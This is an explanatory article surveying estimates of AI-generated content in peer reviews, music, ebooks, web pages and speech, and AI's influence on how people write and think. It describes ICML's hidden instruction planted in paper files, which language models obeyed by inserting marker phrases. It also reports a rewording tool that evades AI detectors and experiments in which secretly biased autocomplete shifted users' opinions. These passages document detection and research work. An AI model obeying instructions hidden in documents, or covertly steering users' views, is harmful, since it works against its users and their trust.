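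Saha and colleagues tested the commercial version of EditLens, Pangram 3.0, on reviews with five levels of AI assistance. The table gives the results for their harder set, which used five newer models and several prompts per level.

| Review | Pangram labels it "AI" | GPTZero labels it "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Generated with extra reviewing tips in the prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% |
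| Expanded by a model from a person's points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by a person and polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by a person alone | 0% | 1.0% |

Both detectors are close to perfect when a review is entirely human-written or entirely AI-generated. Earlier tools were less accurate. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 detectors on reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, and some labelled up to 40% of fully AI-generated reviews as human.

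**How much polishing could explain.** Suppose people had written all 75,800 ICLR reviews themselves and had a model polish every one. Pangram would then label about 3.1% of them "AI", or 2,350 reviews. Errors on polished reviews can therefore explain at most about 3 of the 21 percentage points. Applying the correction formula, with every review that wasn't generated treated as polished, gives

(0.21 − 0.031) / (0.983 − 0.031) = 19%

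The error rate depends on how people polish. It was 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing, 5.5% with a Qwen model, and around 20% with loose prompts that let the model add its own points. If every reviewer had polished with loose prompts, Pangram would have labeled nearly as many reviews "AI" as it did. That is very unlikely, since Pangram found no AI involvement in a large minority of the reviews. The label is also not simply a mistake when the prompts are loose, because some of the content is the model's.

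Reviews that a model expanded from a person's points could account for the entire 21%. Pangram labels 92.6% of such reviews "AI", so it would report 21% if 22.7% of reviews were written this way and none were generated from scratch.

That number is plausible. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, surveyed its reviewers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of those allowed limited AI use had asked a model to expand notes or bullet points into full text. ICLR reviewers may have done so less often, and a reviewer who did it once probably didn't do it for every paper. Some reviewers certainly had a model write everything, but expanded notes could easily make up a large part of the 21%.

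The figure could also be too low. Saha and colleagues ran AI-generated reviews through a commercial tool that rewords text to avoid detection, and Pangram then labelled only 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "mixed".

The 21% figure is therefore good evidence that a model chose most of the words in about a fifth of ICLR's reviews. It is much weaker evidence that a fifth of reviews contain no human judgement, which is how most people would understand "fully AI-generated".

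### Comparing ideas instead of wording

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector that tries to establish whose ideas a review contains. It relies on the tendency of different models to raise the same points about a paper, while human reviewers raise more varied ones. It works in four steps:

1. Several language models each write a review of the same paper.
2. A model splits all the reviews into single claims and keeps the judgements, suggestions and questions. It drops plain summary.
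3. For each claim in the review under test, the detector finds the most similar claim in the machine-written reviews and scores the similarity.
4. A classifier combines these scores with measures of wording, such as perplexity, and labels the review as human, AI-refined or AI-generated.

The typical similarity was about 0.73 for AI-generated reviews and about 0.64 for human ones. Reviews that a model had only polished also scored about 0.64, because polishing changes the wording but not the points. On test reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, the detector correctly labelled 91% of generated reviews and 92% of polished ones.

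Duarte and colleagues then ran Sem-Detect and EditLens on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| AI-refined | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true labels, and Duarte and colleagues do not claim that their result is correct. But each detector's known error rates explain part of the disagreement.

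Sem-Detect labels 35% of human reviews as refined, so its human share is too low. If *h* is the true human share, 64% of those reviews get the right label. About 5% of the refined reviews also end up labelled human. Taking the generated share as 5%,

0.64*h* + 0.05(0.95 − *h*) = 0.34

which gives an *h* of about 50%. EditLens's 44% probably needs to come down, because Pangram labelled three-quarters of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews as human. The two detectors therefore roughly agree that somewhat under half of the reviews, or perhaps half, involved no AI.

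They disagree far more about generated reviews. When Duarte and colleagues tested Sem-Detect on models and prompts it had not been trained on, the share of generated reviews it caught fell from 91% to 65%. If it missed that many at ICLR, the true share would be about 8%. It also labels up to 3.5% of refined reviews as generated, which would lower the estimate to about 3%. Both figures are still far below 24%.

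Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes may account for much of the remaining gap. EditLens would label such a review AI-generated, since the wording is the model's. Sem-Detect would probably label many of them refined, since the main points came from a person, though its training data contains no reviews of this kind. Both detectors could then be roughly right, with EditLens measuring who chose the words and Sem-Detect measuring who had the ideas. Alternatively, the models people used in late 2025 may raise more varied points than the older ones Sem-Detect compares against, which would make its 5% too low. Testing the detectors on expanded reviews with known histories would help to settle this.

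### ICML's check by watermark

ICML found a way to count some AI-written reviews without judging their style. It had two rules for reviewers in 2026. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to review under the ban.

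The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file where human readers wouldn't see it but a language model would process it. The instruction was to use two phrases, which the organisers drew at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. A review containing both phrases had almost certainly come from a model that had been given the file.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. A person looked at every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only noticed and mentioned the instruction. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false flag among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban.

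No detector based on wording comes close to that level of certainty, but the check misses a great deal, so the 795 reviews are a minimum. It catches reviewers who upload the file and paste the reply with little editing. News of the check was public for almost the whole review period, so anyone who wanted to avoid it could. The models also didn't always follow the hidden instruction, though most did more than 80% of the time in tests.

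Kim and colleagues' figures show how much larger the total could be. The organisers had randomly assigned reviewers to one of two rules. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously after the reviewing ended and ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
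| Reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey probably understates rule-breaking because answering was voluntary, reporting AI use meant admitting to a broken promise, and Kim and colleagues excluded everyone caught through the watermark. The 22.5% includes people who used a model only to understand the paper, which isn't detectable in the review.

Pangram's 51.8% may be too high as a measure of rule-breaking, because the ban exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. Saha and colleagues accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 11 of the results "mixed". Grammar checkers could therefore account for up to 11 of the 51.8 percentage points. Some reviewers may also have picked up a model's style without using one. The true figure for reviews under the ban is probably between the share of reviewers who admit using AI and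 Pangram's estimate, which are still far apart.

The ban lowered the share of reviews with signs of AI by about a fifth among reviewers randomly assigned to it. Many reviewers under the permissive rule also broke their rule. In the survey, 36.5% reported at least one use it prohibited, 16.2% said a model had drafted an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% said one had identified a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Those who admitted to questionable use often blamed their workload. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

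Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and summarise their reviews for the final decision, also use models. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had done so, and nearly half of those who described their use had asked a model to combine points from different reviews. No published estimate of the AI-generated share of reviews includes area chairs' summaries.

### Whether AI reviews change the scores

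Emi found that the more AI-generated text a review at ICLR 2026 contained, the higher the score it gave. He takes this as evidence that reviewers are letting AI judge papers for them, since a model that only reworded people's opinions would leave the average score unchanged. Russo and colleagues' *The AI Review Lottery* (2025) also reported that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and acceptance rates.

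Emi's argument assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise score papers like everyone else. But a reviewer who knows little about a paper's topic might be both more generous and more likely to ask a model for help.

ICML's experiment avoids this problem because the organisers assigned the rules at random. They moved 1,686 papers, a tenth of those whose authors accepted the permissive rule, to the ban. Those papers averaged 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the others averaged 3.32. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better, partly because of their length.

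The experiment rules out a large effect on scores from the kind of AI use that the ban prevented. The share of reviews in which Pangram found signs of AI was about 22 percentage points lower for papers that ICML moved to the ban. If AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, papers under the permissive rule would have averaged about 0.11 points higher (0.5 × 0.22). The actual difference was 0.01, and chance would rarely shift it by more than 0.04. An effect of a tenth of a point on a review's score would be too small to detect.

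The reviewers who obeyed the ban were probably those who would otherwise have used a model to polish their reviews, so there was little reason for scores to change. Reviewers willing to paste in a whole machine-written review may well have ignored the ban, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether fully generated reviews are more generous.

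## What is published and what people read, hear or watch

Each peer review has a handful of readers, so a count of reviews is a fair guide to how much AI text authors and editors read. In most other media, such as songs, books and websites, a few works get most of the attention and many get none, so the AI-generated share of what people publish can differ greatly from the share of what they read, hear or watch.

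The *audience share* gives each item a weight:

audience share = Σ*aᵢxᵢ* / Σ*aᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the attention that item *i* receives, such as plays, sales or minutes of reading, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the item is AI-generated and 0 otherwise. If every item received the same attention, the audience share would equal the share of items that are AI-generated.

Suppose a streaming service receives 1,000 songs in a day, half of them AI-generated. Listeners play each AI song 10 times on average and each human song 990 times. AI songs are 50% of uploads but get 5,000 of the 500,000 plays, or 1%. The share of plays also depends heavily on hits. If one of the AI songs got 100,000 plays, AI's share of plays would rise to about 17.5%, while its share of uploads would stay at 50%.

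### Music

Deezer received about 20,000 AI tracks a day in April 2025, or 18% of its uploads, according to the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. It now receives more than four times as many, but AI tracks still get only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. Bots or automated players generate fraudulent plays to collect royalties.

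Removing the fake plays from both the AI total and the overall total leaves AI tracks with 0.2% to 0.5% of genuine listening (0.15 × 1% / 0.92 and 0.15 × 3% / 0.92). This is a rough minimum, because 85% is Deezer's upper figure for fraud among AI plays and comes from the year before. But the estimate is close to what two other services report.

| Service | AI share of new tracks | AI share of plays |
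|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3%, or about 0.2% to 0.5% without fake plays |
| Apple Music | More than a third | Under 0.5% |
| Qobuz | Not in its published statistics | 0.38% |

The Apple figures come from an interview with Oliver Schusser, Apple's vice president for music, summarised in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. They imply a gap of more than 65 to 1. The figure for Qobuz, a French service for listeners who want high sound quality, comes from TechRadar's *No, AI music isn't taking over the world*. Qobuz also found that more than a third of AI albums had never been played, even by the people who uploaded them.

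The gap exists partly because uploads are all new, while plays include decades of older songs. Suppose songs from the past year get a fifth of all plays, and half of those songs are AI-generated. If listeners treated AI and human songs alike, AI would get 10% of plays. An actual share of 0.3% would mean that an average new human song gets about 66 times as many plays as an average new AI song. Ignoring the older songs would put the difference at about 330 times.

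Streaming services also influence how much AI music people hear. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why they get a low share of plays. Its figure therefore can't show how much AI music people would hear on a service that recommended it freely. None of the three figures covers Spotify, which, according to TechRadar, has done less against AI music.

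A few AI acts have found an audience. *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), from the American public radio station KIOS, reports that Xania Monet and Breaking Rust have reached the Billboard charts. Monet is a fictional singer created by the poet Telisha Jones, who uses the music generator Suno to turn her words into songs. Because Jones wrote the words, it is debatable whether Monet's hit should count as AI-generated.

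Deezer's finding that nearly 57% of new subscribers had an AI track in their playlists is consistent with AI music having an audience share below 1%. If 0.3% of the tracks people save are AI-generated, someone who has saved 300 tracks has a 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or 59%, chance of having at least one AI track. As Wendel notes, these subscribers had come from other services, so they had probably saved the AI tracks where Deezer's restrictions did not apply.

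### How Deezer identifies AI tracks

Deezer's detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. People usually can't hear them, and they rarely occur in real recordings. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a paper on detecting AI music, explains one kind. Many generators first produce a compressed version of the music and then expand it to full audio with an operation called a transposed convolution, which builds the sound out of overlapping blocks. If the size of the blocks isn't a multiple of the distance between them, some points are covered by more blocks than others, which leaves a regular ripple.

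Two Fourier transforms make the ripple easier to find. The first breaks a sound into its frequencies, where the ripple appears as a faint, evenly spaced pattern. The second, applied to the strengths of those frequencies, picks out anything that repeats at regular intervals, including this pattern.

Each generator leaves its own traces, so Deezer can also tell which one made a track. The company says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, the correction formula would change an AI share of 50% by about 0.1 percentage points. But these are Deezer's own figures, and they probably apply to generators it already knows, such as Suno and Udio. Deezer says it can add others once it has examples of their output, and that its detector is getting better at recognising generators it has no examples from.

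Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* cites a *Rolling Stone* investigation which found that leading producers and songwriters quietly use AI generators in their work. If an established singer records a song that began as a Suno draft, millions of people might hear it without adding to the AI share. The audience share for music with any AI involvement could be many times higher than 0.5%.

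### AI sites in search results

People find many web pages through search engines, so search results are closer to what they read than a random sample of the web is. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 articles from the advice site wikiHow and collected the sites in the top 20 results. Of the 10,232 sites with enough prose to classify, machine-written text dominated 10.0%. In a random sample of 10,479 sites from Common Crawl, the figure was 4.3%.

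The higher AI share in Bing's results may reflect the different ages of the samples rather than Bing favouring AI sites. The Common Crawl sample went back to 2020, so it included many sites from before ChatGPT, while all the searches were recent. Among the 764 sites that Common Crawl first collected in 2024 or 2025, the AI share was 10.1%, the same as in the search results.

The larger follow-up by He and Govindan used 10,000 searches from 2025 and found machine-dominated text on 13.6% of sites in Bing's results, compared with 7.3% of sites in Common Crawl samples from 2020 to 2026. They also attribute the difference mainly to dates. Bing ranked the AI sites only slightly lower than other sites, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. AI sites and other sites appeared in the results about equally often, with an average of 6.1 and 6.0 links per site, so weighting sites by how often Bing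 showed them would hardly change the 13.6%.

Most users would still come across these sites. At least one of the top ten results led to an AI-dominated site in 43.8% of searches. All the searches were how-to questions, though, and advice articles are easy to generate in bulk. The share is probably lower when people search for a shop, a news story or a particular website.

The Bing results are consistent with Graphite's suspicion that AI articles do badly in search, because He and Govindan compared positions only among sites already in the top 20. If a search engine left out most AI articles, the remaining ones could still rank as well as anything else. The AI share was 13.6% among sites in the results and about 50% among Graphite's new articles. That gap fits this explanation, but it would also fit a search engine that ignored whether articles were AI-generated, since many of the results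 are older sites. Like He and Govindan's figure for Common Crawl, the 13.6% is a lower bound.

Many AI sites seem to depend on search for their readers. In He and Govindan's study, 3.1% of AI sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, so AI sites apparently earn money from single visits. One owner ran 18 sites on narrow subjects such as eggs, each with at least 8,000 posts under an invented author's name. A group of 32 other sites carried no advertising and linked to websites that pay for links to raise their search rankings. Text like this adds to the AI share of the web but is meant for search engines rather than people.

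### What Americans met while browsing

Browsing records are better evidence of what people read than search results are. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used browsing data from 900 American adults for March 2025. About six in ten visited at least one search page with an AI-generated summary that month. Few visited pages that discussed AI in any depth.

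The six in ten figure is the share of people who saw an AI summary at least once, so it doesn't measure how much of what they read was AI-written. The web estimates leave these summaries out, because search engines generate them when someone types a query and Common Crawl's archive of published pages does not capture them.

In a second analysis of the data, Pew found that Google users clicked an ordinary link in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did, according to RealityMine, whose technology collects the data. This doesn't prove that summaries reduced clicks, because they may appear more often for simple questions that a sentence can answer. If summaries do reduce clicks, AI's share of what people read could rise without anyone publishing another AI page. In 100 searches with summaries, people would see up to 100 pieces of AI text and click ordinary links in eight.

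### Books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied English-language ebooks on Amazon. The number of new titles rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books and counted a book as AI if Pangram did not classify the preview as fully human. The AI share of new titles was close to zero until 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

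The growth in releases provides a way to check the estimate without a detector. If people had kept writing 100,000 books a month and AI accounted for all the growth, the AI share in late 2025 would be at least (300,000 − 100,000) / 300,000, or 67%, which is close to the detector's figure. A preview may still not represent the rest of the book, for example if an author used AI only for the introduction.

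The estimate covers only Amazon's ebooks. Publishers register most traditional books under an international number, the ISBN, and new ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

Sales figures are private, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales closely. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings and human books 81.9. The average across the sample was 59.4, which implies that AI books made up about 30% of the sample and received about 3% of the ratings.

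That comparison is unfair to AI books because many of the human ones came out earlier and had longer to collect ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books from the same category and month, adjusted for age, and found that AI books had 61% fewer ratings. If that gap applied to total ratings, AI books would receive about 37% of the ratings for books from a month in which AI wrote 60% of the titles. Their true share is probably well below that, because the 61% describes typical books, while a few bestsellers receive a large part of all ratings. AI has apparently produced few bestsellers, since the increase in new titles did not raise the readership of the 200 most-rated books in each category and month.

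Most of the gap comes from who uses AI. Authors whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to adopt it, and when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books made Amazon's new releases 7% more valuable to readers in 2025, though a retitled version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest.

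Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, came closer to measuring an audience share directly. They ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres from January 2023 to March 2026, and matched each novel to daily sales data that cover about 95% of ebooks sold on Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the titles and a smaller share of sales, but some sold in commercial numbers. None of the novels carried a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

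They also found that AI novels displaced novels with no detected AI text near the top of the sales rankings. Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found that authors who were already active before ChatGPT have released more books since 2023. Both findings can be true, because an author can publish as many books as before but sell fewer copies of each, and a ranking has a fixed number of places. Self-published romance novelists also face more direct competition from AI than the average Amazon author.

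### Images and video

The image studies that Reimers and Waldfogel review measure supply. Goldberg and Lam found that generative tools increased the number and variety of pictures in a large stock-image marketplace and sharply displaced non-AI ones. Another study found that artists who drew in anime and manga styles produced less after image generators appeared. Neither result gives the AI-generated share of the images people see, because a stock image might appear on a newspaper's front page or never be used.

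An estimate of AI's share of video viewing would depend on whether it counted views or minutes. If someone watches 30 AI clips of 20 seconds each and then a 100-minute film made by people, AI accounts for 30 of the 31 views (97%) but only 10 of the 110 minutes (9%). The number of AI videos uploaded to a platform could not replace either figure, since AI's share of uploads in music is very different from its share of listening.

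### The data a better estimate would need

To estimate soundly how much of what people read, hear or watch is AI-generated, one needs a sample of what they consumed, a measure of how much attention each item got, and a reliable way to identify AI-generated items, and few outsiders have all three.

| Medium | Measure of attention | Who holds it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Plays | Streaming services | Bots, and rules about what to recommend |
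| Books | Copies sold or borrowed | Amazon, and firms that track its sales | Older books have had longer to sell |
| Web pages | Visits or reading time | Search engines, browser makers and research panels | Automated visits, and who agrees to join a panel |
| Video | Views or minutes watched | Video platforms | Clips that start playing by themselves |

Amazon is unusually well placed to compare the AI-generated share of the books it lists with the AI-generated share of its book sales. It requires authors to declare AI-generated text, though it doesn't show buyers the declarations, and it has sales figures for every book. Outside researchers have to estimate both AI use and sales.

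Bots distort music figures the most, because fake plays earn money. Most services pay royalties from a shared pool according to each artist's share of plays, as KIOS explains, so fake plays take income from other artists. AI makes this easier by supplying enough songs for a fraudster to spread fake plays thinly, which probably attracts less suspicion than millions of plays of one track. The Decoder reports that a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million in royalties by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

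Even so, AI tracks probably account for a minority of fake plays. On Deezer's figures, 85% of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the catalogue. If AI tracks received no more than 3% of all plays in 2025, their fake plays made up at most 2.55% of the total, which is less than a third of the fraud. Apple Music found about two billion fraudulent plays that year, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*, and not all of those were of AI music either. The filters matter because a service that missed half of its bots would overstate the audience for the tracks they played.

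Tracking a panel of real people avoids most of the bot problem. The 900 people in Pew Research Center's browsing study belong to a survey panel and let the polling company Ipsos record what they visit. Of 1,102 active members who qualified, 992 agreed to share their data. Running a detector on the pages they read would estimate how much of that text is AI-generated, although pages behind a login would be hard to collect.

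The AI-generated share of what people read would probably be lower than the share of published pages, since AI text is less common on well-linked sites and in large newspapers. False positives would therefore distort it more. Weighting pages by attention also means that one false positive on a page everyone in the panel visits counts as much as hundreds of correct flags on pages with a single reader.

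## AI's influence on what people write and say themselves

Counts of AI-generated pages, songs and books exclude what people produce without a model's help, but models can also influence what people write and say on their own. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day may start to say "meticulous" where they used to say "careful". The person still chose the word, so it belongs in the human share, and a detector that flags it as AI-generated is wrong. An AI-generated share of 10% therefore does not show how much models have influenced the other 90%.

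Speech is better evidence than published writing of AI's influence on people's own word choice, because people can't paste text into a conversation. In published writing, nobody can tell whether a writer adopted a word or pasted it from AI output. That includes the news texts in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, where the words that models overuse became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while ordinary words became 4.5% less common.

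### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in paper abstracts. But speakers often prepare these talks in writing, and may use a chatbot to do so.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied podcasts and later extended their data to April 2026. They started with 1.4 million English-language episodes and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. A classifier trained on human ratings then removed episodes that sounded scripted, leaving 824,634.

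To find the words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models polish human texts and compared the wording before and after. "Delve" came out at or near the top. They then estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. For this they used a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose combined frequency had followed that of "delve" until November 2022. If the estimate for a month is 100 episodes containing "delve" and 144 contain it, the word is 44% above its expected level.

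| Podcast category | "Delve", 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve", most recent months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was slightly below its expected level even in the early period. The rise in science podcasts is well established (95% interval 22% to 63%), but the 9% figure for the general sample is only weak evidence of a rise.

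Of the 36 words that GPT models favour most, 28 became more common than expected in science podcasts (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly). "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found no similar change, so the timing points to ChatGPT.

The podcasts are weaker evidence of how the words reached the speakers. A host might read out questions that a chatbot drafted, and the classifier that screens out scripted talk is only about 90% accurate. Podcasters are also a self-selected group.

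The later fall in spoken use of "delve" resembles the one in preprint abstracts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers, too, began to avoid the word so they wouldn't sound like a machine. If so, AI is still affecting their speech, but now by making them use the word less.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

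Random assignment makes this good evidence that people pick up a chatbot's words without meaning to. It doesn't show how long they keep them, since the test took place in one session. The researchers describe the effect as similar in size to that found in conversations between humans. But hundreds of millions of people talk to a handful of models, so one company's choice of vocabulary can reach all of them at once.

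### Writing suggestions and a common style

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how autocomplete suggestions affect writers from different countries. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

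The suggestions made the two groups' writing more similar. The similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic, measured with embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A classifier trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, close to the 55% that always guessing "Indian" would have achieved on the emails written with AI.

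AI moved Indian participants' writing towards unassisted American writing about twice as much as it moved American participants' writing towards unassisted Indian writing, though both shifts were small. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants who described Diwali without AI mentioned the goddess Laxmi and worship at home, while those with AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

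Corrected grammar does not explain the change, because AI reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups. Text length probably doesn't either, since the essays were all about equally long. But the sample is small, and the statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. For example, the comparison without AI uses 2,784 pairs of texts written by only 53 people. Three Indian participants with AI named sushi as their favourite food and none without AI did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

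Another, simpler reason for the convergence is that much of the text came from the same AI. On average, its suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42% in the Americans'. The experiment therefore shows what AI-assisted writing looks like, but not whether the Indian participants would write differently the next day without help.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in the English of research abstracts. These traces are weaker in abstracts written since language models came into use, and having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened them further. The study treats the rewriting result as an upper bound on the effect of language models, because authors rarely have a model rewrite everything.

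*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reviews controlled studies and concludes that they partly support the claim that AI makes writing more alike. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, people who saw story ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. Each writer therefore gains from using the model even if readers get less variety, so the trend is hard for individuals to resist.

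### Suggestions that shift opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

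Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue for the side it favoured. Convenience explained some of this, since people who finished quickly followed the model more closely, but those who spent four to six minutes on the post also shifted. In a survey of their own views afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

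A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, published in March 2026, found the same effect on more divisive questions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading the same arguments as a list. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

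The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. A perfect detector would classify their essays as human-written because they contain no machine wording, yet the model had influenced the opinions in them. This is the clearest case of an influence that the AI-generated share can't measure. The finding is slightly less certain than the main result, because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may differ from the rest.

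*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that AI assistants influence what people write because their users focus on judging and elaborating on suggestions, whereas people writing unaided search their memory for something to say. That would fit the 2023 experiment, where the model's influence was visible from participants' first sentence and did not grow as they read more of its arguments.

Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But the experiments measured only the attitudes people stated soon after writing with a model that researchers had deliberately biased. Commercial assistants may lean less strongly, or in different directions on different issues, and nobody has shown that the shift in attitudes lasts until polling day. Naaman worked on both opinion studies and on the experiment with Indian and American writers, so a replication by an unconnected team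 would add a lot.

### Diversity, tone and accuracy on the web

Dolezal and colleagues estimated that about 35% of new websites contain AI text and tested six common fears about its effects on the web. They found that the diversity of meaning fell and the tone became more positive, but they did not find a rise in checkable falsehoods.

Their study observes websites over time, so it can show that these changes accompanied the growth of AI text but not that AI caused them. The sample begins in August 2022, and four months of data from before ChatGPT's release is too little to show whether new sites were already becoming more alike or more cheerful. The mix of sites may also have changed. Marketing copy is cheerful whoever writes it, so if AI made marketing sites cheaper to set up, the average tone would become more cheerful even if the model's style were no more cheerful than a copywriter's.

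The design also can't separate a change in human writing from a change in the mix of human and AI pages. If human pages score 0.2 on some measure of positive tone and AI pages score 0.4, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.27 when AI pages grow from none to 35% of the total, even if human writing stays the same.

The finding about diversity depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the standard measure responds to text length before it responds to homogenization, a problem Liu also describes in work on question-and-answer sites. Greater diversity on such a measure isn't always an improvement either. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI versions of news articles varied more in wording and framing than the originals but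 dropped facts more often than they added them.

The result on falsehoods seems to conflict with Russell and colleagues' audit of American newspapers, which found far more false claims in AI-labelled articles than in human-labelled ones. Both could be right, since news stories contain many names, dates and quotations that a model can get wrong, while a typical new website may make few claims that anyone could check. A study that finds no rise may also have missed a small one.

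### The loop through training data

The web is also a main source of training text for new language models. Visokay and colleagues note that, as a result, earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of later ones.

In 2024, the best-known worry about this loop was *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the models' perplexity on real text worsened from 20 to 28. When they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

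Rare material disappears first when each model is trained only on the previous model's output. If a phrase occurs once in every 10,000 sentences, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly and writes 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of never using it. The next model then cannot learn the phrase, and it is permanently lost. Over many generations, the output narrows towards what was most common at the start.

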